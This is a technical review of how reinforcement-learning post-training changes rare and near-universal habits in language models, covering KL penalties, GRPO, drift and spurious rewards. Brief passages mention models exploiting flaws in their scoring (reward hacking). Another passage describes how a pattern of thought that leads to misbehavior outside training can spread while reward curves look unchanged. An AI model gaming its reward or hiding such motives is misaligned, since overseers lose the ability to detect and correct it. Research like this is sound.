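Razin and colleagues studied slow learning from uniform rewards in GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small models by today's standards. Their bound on the gradient contains the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. To derive it, they split the rollouts into two sets. Rollouts whose rewards are within a distance $c$ of the average contribute at most in proportion to $c$, because nearly equal rewards nearly cancel. Rollouts further away contribute in proportion to their total probability, which Chebyshev's inequality limits to the variance divided by $c^2$. Setting $c$ to the standard deviation to the power 2/3 gives both limits the same order of magnitude.

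They then looked for prompts with this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, many prompts had a low average reward, and the reward barely varied between outputs. One of the three was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, a habit from pretraining. On such prompts, nearly all of its likely outputs scored about equally badly.

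Reinforcement learning improved prompts with little initial reward spread less than others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On a dataset of movie reviews, where most prompts with little spread already scored well, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Reinforcement learning did worse relative to fine-tuning on datasets where prompts with little spread were more common.

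These comparisons can't show whether the small gradient itself was the cause. The model might instead have failed to sample good outputs, making the gradient estimates poor. Razin and colleagues therefore built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling.

The experiments used three classifiers, two for images and one for the similarity of sentence pairs. The first stage trained each network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example. In the second stage, one label per example received a reward of 1 and all others received −1. For some examples, the first stage had trained the network to almost never choose the rewarded label. These cases resemble a penalized habit, because the network kept choosing among labels that all scored −1.

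Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time. It succeeded easily on examples whose rewarded label was among the familiar ones, and supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds. In a further experiment, the familiar wrong labels earned a fairly high reward, but training still failed to reach the best label, because the obstacle was the lack of variation and not a low reward.

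They also proved this difference in training time for a linear classifier trained in very small steps. Reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of one over the variance of the reward, while supervised fine-tuning takes at most on the order of the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. For a rare exception the variance is about $\varepsilon\Delta^2$, so with a fixed $\Delta$ these bounds agree with the $1/\varepsilon$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the two-option calculation.

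### Failed fixes and a short round of fine-tuning

Razin and colleagues next tried three standard adjustments on NarrativeQA. Their results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
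| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

All nine adjusted runs did worse than the default. A higher learning rate and Adam both rescale the whole update, so neither increases the contribution of prompts with uniform rewards relative to other prompts.

Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and makes rare outputs more common. A temperature of 2 would raise an exception rate of 0.001 to about 3 percent, but it would also make every other unlikely token in the text more likely. Razin and colleagues expected temperature and entropy bonuses to produce gradients that mostly do not point toward higher reward, because there are so many possible outputs. This explains how an entropy bonus could help when there are only five options but make a language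 model worse.

A round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward more than fivefold. After a shorter round, with 40 percent of the usual fine-tuning steps and only 1 percent of the inputs, reinforcement learning still reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full round. Fine-tuning also considerably reduced the number of prompts with little variation in reward.

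The fine-tuning examples were correct answers, so they taught the task as well as creating variation, and Razin and colleagues attribute only part of the benefit to variation. The two-option calculation shows that this part can be large. If the exception rate starts at one in a million, about 9 units of fine-tuning raise it to 1 percent. Reward then needs 108 units to raise it to 50 percent, compared with a million without the fine-tuning.

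Razin and colleagues presented a small spread of rewards as a more relevant explanation for small gradients in language models than near-certain choices. Earlier theory, including the work of Mei and colleagues, dealt with policies that almost always choose the same action, but Razin and colleagues wrote that language models rarely produce such distributions.

That view is reasonable for complete outputs, but a habit is only one feature of an output. A model can write its algebra in countless ways and still copy the cue every time, so its distribution over whole rollouts can be far from certain even when the choice to copy is saturated. Their bound still applies here because all those different rollouts score 0. Uniform rewards remained common in later systems, such as the one in *Selective Rollout*, although problems that are too easy or too hard can also cause them.

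### Weighting updates by surprise

Jincheng Mei returned to the problem of bad corners six years later. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyze a change to the update called Delightful Policy Gradient. It multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{A(a)\,\ell(a)}{\eta}\right), \qquad \ell(a) = -\ln \pi(a)$$

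Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, $A(a)$ is the advantage of option $a$, and $\eta$ is a temperature. The surprisal $\ell(a)$ is large for rare options and close to zero for common ones. The weight is near 1 for a rare success, near 0 for a rare failure, and about 0.5 for an option the model almost always chooses. As the temperature approaches zero, the update drops every term with a negative advantage.

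Dropping failures helps because options worse than the habit can lower the average reward enough that training reinforces the habit. Suppose the habit has a probability of 98 percent and a reward of 0.9, while a better option with a reward of 1 and a worse one with a reward of 0 each have a probability of 1 percent. The average reward is 0.892. The habit's reward is 0.008 above average, and since its probability is close to 1, its logit rises by almost that amount. The better option's reward is 0.108 above average, but since its probability is 1 percent, its logit rises by only about 0.001. The habit's logit therefore rises about seven times as fast as the better option's, even though the habit earns less reward.

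At a temperature of 1, the weights in this example are 0.50 for the habit, 0.62 for the better option and less than 0.02 for the worse one. Because the worse option contributes almost nothing to the update, the habit's logit falls and the better option's rises.

Mei and Osband prove that, in the zero-temperature limit, training near such a corner either brings the best option level with the habit or leaves the neighborhood of the corner within a time of

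$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{habit}}}{\pi_{\text{best}}}$$

for $K$ options, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the total starting probability of everything except the habit. The result requires the best option to have at least a fraction $1/K$ of that total. They describe the escape time as logarithmic, which is correct for the ratio of the two probabilities. But the bound also divides by $\varepsilon_0$, so it still grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon_0$ when all alternatives to the habit are rare.

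When the only options are a habit and an exception, the method gives no speedup. There is no worse option to remove, and since the weights are at most 1, the update can't push the exception up more than ordinary training does. The paper's formula for the difference between the logits gives $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta$ for the zero-temperature update and $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ for the ordinary one, so the new update is slightly slower. The method addresses competition among alternatives but doesn't shorten the wait for a rare exception.

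Mei and Osband simulated a choice among three options and reduced the reward difference between the best option and the favored one from 0.5 to 0.01. The time ordinary policy gradient took to escape the favored option grew faster than the inverse of that difference, while the new method's time grew almost in proportion to the inverse.

Their other experiment more closely resembles a trained-in habit. They spent between 1 and 10,000 steps training a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. The longer the network had been trained to give the wrong answer, the more errors it still made after ordinary policy gradient training. With the new method, the final error rate was about the same however long the habit had been trained.

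The proof doesn't explain this result, because on most images the habitual digit is wrong and scores 0, so no other answer is worse. The network also shares its parameters across all images, so a few unlikely successes on some images could change its answers on many others. The method gives these successes more weight than likely ones.

Shared parameters can also make the method fail. Mei and Osband construct an example with two equally common situations and one parameter that sets the probability $p$ of an action in both. The action earns 10 points in the first situation and loses 100 in the second, while the alternative earns 0 in each. The best policy is never to take the action, and ordinary policy gradient moves steadily toward it. The zero-temperature update drops the large losses because they have negative advantages. The action's gains in the first situation still push $p$ up, and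 only the alternative's better-than-average result in the second pushes it down. Training settles at $p = 1/11$, or about 9 percent, where the model loses about 4 points per attempt on average. At a temperature of 1, it settles at about 12 percent.

They see the example as a limit on what they can prove, and cite the MNIST result as evidence that the method can still work in networks. In a language model, the danger would be greatest for a habit that helped a little on some prompts and did serious damage on others, because the method would discount the rollouts that show the damage.

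## Does the KL penalty hold a universal habit in place?

The reference model usually has the same habits as the model in training, so the KL penalty could preserve a habit that reward would otherwise remove. At a weight of 0.001, which several recent recipes use, a habit that lowers reward by a full point would still almost vanish if training ran long enough, and the penalty would add about 0.1 percent to the time needed. A habit that doesn't affect reward would end up as common as it was in the reference model.

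### Where training would end

The policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty has an exact formula, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to reinterpret this kind of training:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The exponential raises the probability of high-reward rollouts relative to the others, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, is short. Solving the formula for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the training objective gives

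$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

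Dividing the formula for one rollout by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds between two rollouts with equal rewards therefore stay the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. If the reference model's answers are right equally often with and without the sentence about checking, the sentence stays as frequent as it was in that model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identifies equal rewards as one reason training leaves so little variety in a model's outputs. The paper also notes that lowering $\beta$ does not help a rare good solution catch up with a common one.

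If the reference model never departs from the habit, the optimum doesn't either, because zero times any exponential is zero. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct completions are too rare to appear in any realistic sample.

For a penalized habit, suppose that every exception scores $\Delta$ more than every rollout with the habit. Writing $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the exception rate of the reference model and $\varepsilon^*$ for the rate at the optimum,

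$$\ln\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} = \ln\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

An exception rate of one in a million corresponds to log-odds of −13.8. With $\Delta = 1$, the outcome depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Rise in log-odds | Exception rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 99.999% |
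| 0.001 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The jump between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$ occurs because the KL penalty for abandoning the habit falls below the reward gained. Abandoning the habit entirely would earn one point of reward and put the model at a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference. The resulting penalty is 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is more than the reward, but only 0.55 at $\beta = 0.04$. The penalty equals the reward at a $\beta$ of about 0.072.

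At $\beta = 0.04$, smaller rewards for dropping a habit can leave it in most rollouts. Deducting half a point for the sentence about checking would raise the log-odds of omitting it by 12.5, and 21 percent of rollouts would end up without it. Deducting a tenth of a point would only increase the rollouts without it from 1 to 12 in a million. At $\beta = 0.001$, even a tenth of a point raises the log-odds by 100, which is more than enough to remove the habit.

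The KL penalty protects the copied answer less than the average reward gap suggests, because rollouts that ignore the cue do not all score the same. Suppose one in ten of these rollouts solves the problem, so $\Delta$ is 0.1. The optimum favors the successful ones specifically, and each of them scores one point more than a copied answer. At $\beta = 0.04$, the log-odds of ignoring the cue rise by 22.7, whereas a constant gap of 0.1 would raise them by only 2.5.

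Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with keeping a model's outputs fluent and varied. They argued that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that at a small weight, such as $\beta = 0.001$, the best policy is already close to doing this, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that the penalty only counteracts a pressure from the reward objective, and needs careful tuning even to do that. These positions are compatible, since a penalty can preserve variety at a large $\beta$ and fail to at a small one, but neither setting makes a neutral habit less common.

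### The penalty that GRPO applies

All of this assumes that the code applies the exact KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that it often doesn't. Programs can't sum over every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from sampled rollouts. The estimate is right on average, but differentiating it can still give the wrong gradient.

The correct version subtracts the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from the reward. GRPO instead adds a less noisy estimate directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. With a single choice between habit and exception, the average pull toward the reference is then $\beta(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}})$, where $\varepsilon$ is the current exception rate. That is the gradient of a different divergence, with the trained model and the reference swapped. It balances the push from reward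 when

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta = \beta\,(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

For very rare exceptions and a $\Delta$ larger than $\beta$, the solution is close to $\varepsilon = 1 - \beta/\Delta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, exceptions would end up in about 90 percent of rollouts, compared with 2.2 percent under the exact penalty. GRPO's penalty therefore does much less to hold in place a habit that greatly lowers reward than the standard formula implies, even before counting the division by the standard deviation.

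The result for neutral habits still holds after this change. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum under the swapped divergence. At that optimum, each rollout's probability is its reference probability times a factor that depends only on its reward, so rollouts with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy.

Some training code has no KL penalty in effect, whatever its value of $\beta$, because it puts the simple log-ratio into the loss, where the average gradient of that term is zero. Shah and colleagues used this version to fine-tune two mid-sized open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on math problems and often found training unstable. The correct version gave better results on math and on science questions outside the training material.

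### How much does the penalty slow the change?

In the choice between habit and exception, let $u$ again be the log-odds of the exception and $u_{\text{ref}}$ its value in the reference model. The exact penalty changes the gradient to

$$\frac{dJ}{du} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[\Delta - \beta\,(u - u_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

At the start of training $u$ equals $u_{\text{ref}}$, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The gradient grows as the model moves away from the reference, but the saturation factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ scales it down just as it scales down the reward gradient.

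Suppose exceptions start at one in a million and score one point more, with $\beta = 0.04$. When they reach 1 percent, the penalty cancels 37 percent of the push from reward. By then, nearly all the time needed to reach even odds has passed, most of it near the starting rate, where the penalty is close to zero. Solving the equation gives a total of about 1,044,000 units of time, compared with about 1,000,000 without a penalty. GRPO's version of the penalty adds about 2 percent to the time instead of 4.

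Experience with explicit KL penalties fits this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that they often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

The penalty has more effect on a habit that has already changed for some other reason. Suppose the reference model omits the sentence about checking in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and the omission doesn't affect reward. If side effects of training have raised the omission rate to half of all rollouts, the pull back toward the reference is $1.73\beta$. If they have only doubled the rate, to 2 in 1,000, the pull is $0.0014\beta$, over a thousand times weaker.

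The penalty barely resists change in the other direction, when the habit becomes more common. If omissions fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the pull back toward the reference model is only $0.000007\beta$. If omissions disappeared altogether, the penalty would be just $0.001\beta$, because the divergence averages over what the trained model writes, and the reference model also assigns that text a high probability. So the penalty can restore a habit that has become noticeably less common, but it does almost nothing to stop a near-universal habit from becoming universal.

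*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a case in which the penalty disrupted learning. The reference policy, which imitated demonstrations, predicted each action with a mean and a variance. The researchers fixed the mean at a level that earned 60 percent of the best possible performance and gradually reduced the variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable, slowed or failed.

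A very confident reference policy can strongly hold a habit in place when actions are continuous, because the KL penalty for moving a bell curve a given distance grows with the inverse of its variance. For a choice between tokens, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of one over the probability that the reference gives the exception. Shifting probability to a one-in-a-million exception therefore adds at most 13.8 nats of divergence.

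### Penalty weights in recent recipes

The KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would already let reward remove a habit that lowers reward by a full point, and many later recipes use a smaller value. *Euston* (2026) describes trying to remove mathematical sycophancy from an 8-billion-parameter model using GRPO with rewards for correct true-or-false verdicts. It sets $\beta$ to 0.001, which it describes as low enough to give the model substantial freedom to move.

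*DCPO* (2025) builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and like DAPO it has no KL penalty. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were also trained without a penalty toward a reference model. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a penalty weight of at least 0.001, because if the penalty is too weak, a model can keep raising its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring while its results on separate tests fall.

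Other recipes measure the penalty from a recent copy of the model. *ReNCE* (2026) measures it from the previous policy, with a weight that starts at 0.001 and adapts during training. In experiments on models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weight of 0.04 and measures from the version that generated the current rollouts. Without this penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. The paper uses a weight of 0.001 for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A penalty measured from a recent copy can steady the updates, but it doesn't pull the model back toward the habits it had at the start.

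Replacing the reference at intervals, as *DeepSeek-R1* did every 400 steps, has a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if every round of training reaches its optimum, the result after $i$ rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a KL weight of $\beta/i$. Each round adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the log-odds. At $\beta = 0.1$, the one-in-a-million exception from the table would reach a probability of 2.2 percent after the first round and 99.8 percent after the second.

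In real training, rounds usually end before reaching the optimum, so resets may weaken the anchor less than the equivalence suggests. Each reset also makes any change so far in a neutral habit part of the new reference. *What Broke & Why* advises developers who want to preserve the original model's abilities to keep the first reference and raise $\beta$ or stop earlier.

### Staying close without a penalty

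Models trained on their own rollouts tend to stay close to their starting point even when $\beta$ is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. They did this dozens of times with different settings and compared the models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was math.

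Models lost more of their old abilities when their KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, was larger. In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, and in the language models it explained 71 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to find out why reinforcement learning changed the model less. The two methods that used the model's own rollouts kept it closer to the starting model than the two that used outside text, whether or not they also trained on wrong answers.

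Their explanation starts from a simple case where rewards are 0 or 1. If you sample many rollouts and keep only the correct ones, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any always-correct distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions on the family of possible policies, policy gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The KL optimum approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero.

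This bias toward nearby solutions preserves a neutral habit. If the sentence about checking appears in 99.9 percent of all rollouts and 99.9 percent of the correct ones, keeping only the correct ones doesn't change its frequency. The bias doesn't preserve the copied answer, because no correct rollout copies the cue, so even the closest always-correct policy ignores the cue every time. The theorem covers where training converges but not how long it takes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds at the scale of the largest models.

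Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *The Path Not Taken*. They argue that a policy gradient step can move the model only slightly from its current state, which limits how far the weights move. They call this the KL anchor, and it concerns the distance between the model before and after one update. Even with no KL penalty, the clip in algorithms such as DAPO keeps each step small, and the steps stayed small in a DAPO run they monitored.

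They also compared the stored weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. But most of the apparently unchanged weights had received updates too small for the 16-bit number format to record. The effect largely disappeared with a higher learning rate, and Shenfeld and colleagues found no unchanged weights when they trained in a 32-bit format.

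A limit on the KL divergence of each step does not limit the total change, because many small steps can add up to a large one. It also barely restricts rare behaviors. Doubling an exception rate of one in a million changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of less than one millionth, so the limit leaves room for such doublings. Near saturation, however, the gradient is too weak to produce them.

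Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can also overturn choices the model was confident about. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. With DAPO, more than 83 percent of positions hardly changed. The original model had been nearly certain at some of the positions that did change, although training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible. A second model, trained with tighter limits, left over 98 percent of positions nearly unchanged and concentrated its changes where the original model had been unsure. The runs differed in clipping as well as in the penalty, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

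In the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the habit of retrying a familiar tool persisted without a KL penalty. When the pretraining games showed a switch of tools in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training cut the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as many rollouts, 15 of 20 runs starting from the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

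## Can a habit become more or less common when reward does not select on it?

Yes, a habit that makes no difference to reward can spread because it was already common, because of chance, or because training on other material changes the parameters that produce it. The first two causes have no effect on a habit that every rollout shares, but training on other material can still strengthen or weaken it.

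### Two equally good ways to succeed

Geodesic's toy model has one prompt and three options, each with its own logit. Two options succeed and earn the same reward, and the third fails. Geodesic's example is a coding task that a model can complete while happy or distressed, with a reward that depends only on the code.

Suppose the options have probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each success has an advantage of +0.2 and the failure has one of −0.8. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by the option's probability times its advantage:

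$$0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04, \qquad 0.2 \times (-0.8) = -0.16$$

The two successes earn the same reward, but the update raises the logit of the more common one three times as much because the model samples it three times as often. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 64.1 percent for the more common success, 19.7 percent for the rarer one and 16.2 percent for the failure. The rarer success has become slightly less likely, even though its reward is above average.

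The gap keeps growing. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,(r^* - \bar{r})$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the commoner and the rarer success, and $r^*$ is the reward they share. As long as the model sometimes fails, $r^*$ is above the average reward $\bar{r}$. Since $\pi_1$ starts above $\pi_2$, the ratio rises, which keeps $\pi_1$ above $\pi_2$, so the ratio goes on rising. If the model never failed, the advantages would be zero and nothing would change.

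Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues, who left open whether the rarer success keeps some share in the end. In this example it does not. The three pushes always add up to zero, so as the failure's logit falls without limit, the other two must rise without limit in total. Barzdukas and colleagues show that $e^{-z_2} - e^{-z_1}$ stays constant for two options with equal rewards, which puts a ceiling on the rarer option's logit $z_2$. The commoner option therefore ends up with nearly all the probability, though it takes a long time:

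| Failures | Commoner success | Rarer success | Rarer success under the natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 87% | 11% | 24.5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 25% |

The natural policy gradient raises the logits of both successes at the same rate, however common each one is, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. The covariance formula describes this kind of update, so it gives no change in the ratio.

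### The same effect on the sentence about checking

The sentence about checking appears in both right and wrong rollouts, so the example needs four options instead of three. Suppose 60 percent of rollouts are right and include the sentence, 20 percent are right and omit it, 15 percent are wrong and include it, and 5 percent are wrong and omit it. The success rate is 80 percent with or without the sentence. The pushes on the four logits, in that order, are +0.12, +0.04, −0.12 and −0.04.

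They look balanced, but the sentence still becomes more common. If $p$ is its frequency and $q$ is the success rate, the ordinary policy gradient initially changes $p$ at the rate

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(2p-1)\; q(1-q)(2q-1)$$

Here the rate is 0.009, or just under one percentage point per unit of time. It would be −0.009 if the success rate were 20 percent. A reward-neutral habit that most rollouts share therefore becomes more common when the model usually succeeds and less common when it usually fails. At $p = 1$ the rate is zero.

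The effect can make a near-universal habit harder to remove later. Suppose 0.1 percent of rollouts omit the sentence and the success rate is again 80 percent. By the time training has raised the success rate to 99 percent, only about 0.025 percent of rollouts omit it, even though reward never favored the sentence as such. In the tabular case, rollouts without the sentence have their own logits and rarely occur, so training barely improves their algebra. Rollouts with the sentence come to succeed more often, and their share grows.

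In a real network, practice at algebra would help both kinds of rollout, so the effect should be weaker. If the choice to write the sentence had its own logit, separate from the algebra, the exact gradient on that logit would be zero. Geodesic lists dependence on the softmax parameterization among its open questions and warns that its toy models are not proof that language models behave this way.

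The experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" also does not settle the question, because Alice's responses scored higher. A direct test would give a model a trait that does not affect reward, vary how common the trait is at the start, and measure how common it is after training. Geodesic proposes this experiment and suggests calling bugs "goblins" as one possible trait.

Geodesic also applies the model to motives. Two patterns of thought complete the training task equally well, but one leads to misbehavior outside training. Whichever pattern is more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other. The reward curves look the same in both cases, so a developer could not tell from them which pattern was spreading.

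### Chance

With exact gradients, two equally rewarded options that start at the same probability stay equally likely. Real training samples a limited number of rollouts, so one option will usually appear more often in the first few groups. That option is reinforced more, so it becomes more likely and appears more often in later groups.

Geodesic simulated many runs of this kind from the same starting point, where the two successes were equally likely. Some runs ended up producing mostly one success, and others mostly the other. Results varied more with small groups and a high learning rate than with large groups and a low one, because updates from larger samples follow the exact gradient more closely.

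Chance can also link a habit to success, as in the group of eight with one exception. The resulting updates average to zero over many groups but do not cancel exactly, so the habit's log-odds drift randomly.

How far a habit wanders depends on how much it varies between rollouts. Suppose the sentence has its own logit, half of all rollouts are right, and each step averages over 512 rollouts at a learning rate of 1. After 10,000 steps, a habit that started in half of the rollouts would typically have moved by about 1.1 in log-odds, to near 25 or 75 percent. A habit with an exception rate of 0.1 percent would typically have moved by only about 0.07, leaving that rate close to 0.1 percent.

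A habit that reward does not select on can still become more or less common by chance, much as gene variants do in genetic drift. In a softmax model, this drift is fastest when the habit appears in about half of rollouts, and it almost stops when the habit appears in nearly all or nearly none. A habit that chance has made nearly universal will therefore tend to stay that way.

### Rewards from a coin flip

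In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with rewards that did not depend on the answers. In the main version, each rollout received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. No habit can change the expected reward in this setup, so any habit that becomes more common must do so for another reason.

One such habit is code reasoning, in which a model writes Python code and then writes down the output it predicts, without running anything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, did this in 65 percent of its answers to the benchmark MATH-500 before training. Training with random rewards gradually raised the frequency to as much as 95.6 percent. It also raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Part of the gain came from the habit, since this model was right much more often when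 it used code.

The model improved by similar amounts when the chance of a reward was 70, 50, 30 or 0.1 percent, though at different speeds. It did not improve when the chance was zero.

Random rewards made code reasoning more common in only some models. The Llama models and one of the OLMo models never wrote code for these problems, and did not start under any of the rewards. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in all but 2 percent of its answers. It was right 21 percent of the time with code and 40 percent of the time without. Its use of code fell when training rewarded correct answers or agreement with the majority of its own earlier answers, but did not fall under random rewards.

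Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in Qwen's code reasoning to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, the update stops raising a token that starts at 1 percent once it reaches 1.2 percent, while a token that starts at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching the limit. They argue that this asymmetry favors what the model already tends to do, so the increases and decreases caused by random rewards no longer cancel out.

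*Spurious Rewards* tested the clipping explanation by turning the clip off in the code and, in other runs, by taking only one update per batch so that the clip never took effect. Without clipping, code reasoning did not reliably increase over 650 steps. Results varied a great deal with the random seed, and accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, much as drift would predict. The paper's 2026 revision moves the clipping explanation into the abstract, which had originally left the mechanism open.

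Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive bounds on the clip's contribution to the update and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, the clip lowers entropy by making likely outputs even more likely, which may or may not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

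Other objections concern the accuracy figures. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that MATH-500 problems had leaked into the training data of Qwen's math models. If so, random rewards may have strengthened memorized answers. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

This has little bearing on the rise in code reasoning, which Shao and colleagues measured separately by searching the answers for the word "python". On both accounts, the clip concentrates probability on what is already likely. A reward-neutral habit can therefore spread because of a detail of the algorithm unrelated to reward. However, the clip acts on differences between sampled tokens, so it cannot affect a habit that has no exceptions.

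### How an update in one context reaches another

The effects so far come from rollouts on the same kind of prompt, but because parameters are shared, training on other kinds of prompts also changes the model's behavior on this one. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, works out how raising or lowering one token's probability in one context changes the probabilities in another.

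Just before its final layer, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features. The final layer computes the logits from them. Suppose the model wrote token $v$ in context $c'$ during training and the rollout had advantage $A$. The logits in any other context $c$ then change by approximately

$$\Delta z(c) \approx \eta\,A\,\langle \phi(c), \phi(c')\rangle\,\big(e_v - \pi(\cdot \mid c')\big) \;+\; \text{a term from changes in the features}$$

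Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\phi(c)$ is the list of features for context $c$. The inner product $\langle \phi(c), \phi(c')\rangle$ is large when the two contexts have similar features. The vector $e_v$ has a 1 for token $v$ and a 0 for every other token.

Tomihari measured the similarity between features from different samples in two small models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and it was never negative. He proves that in this situation the first term of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, in every context. The first term therefore cannot limit the change to the context where the token was rewarded. Finer distinctions between contexts have to come from the second term, which depends on how the rest of the network changes.

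In the habit's own context, the model already gives the habitual token a probability close to 1, so $e_v - \pi(\cdot \mid c')$ is close to zero. Training on that token therefore barely affects other contexts, just as it barely affects the habit itself. But the formula's first term has no corresponding factor for the context being affected, so training elsewhere can move the log-odds of a saturated choice as far as those of an undecided one.

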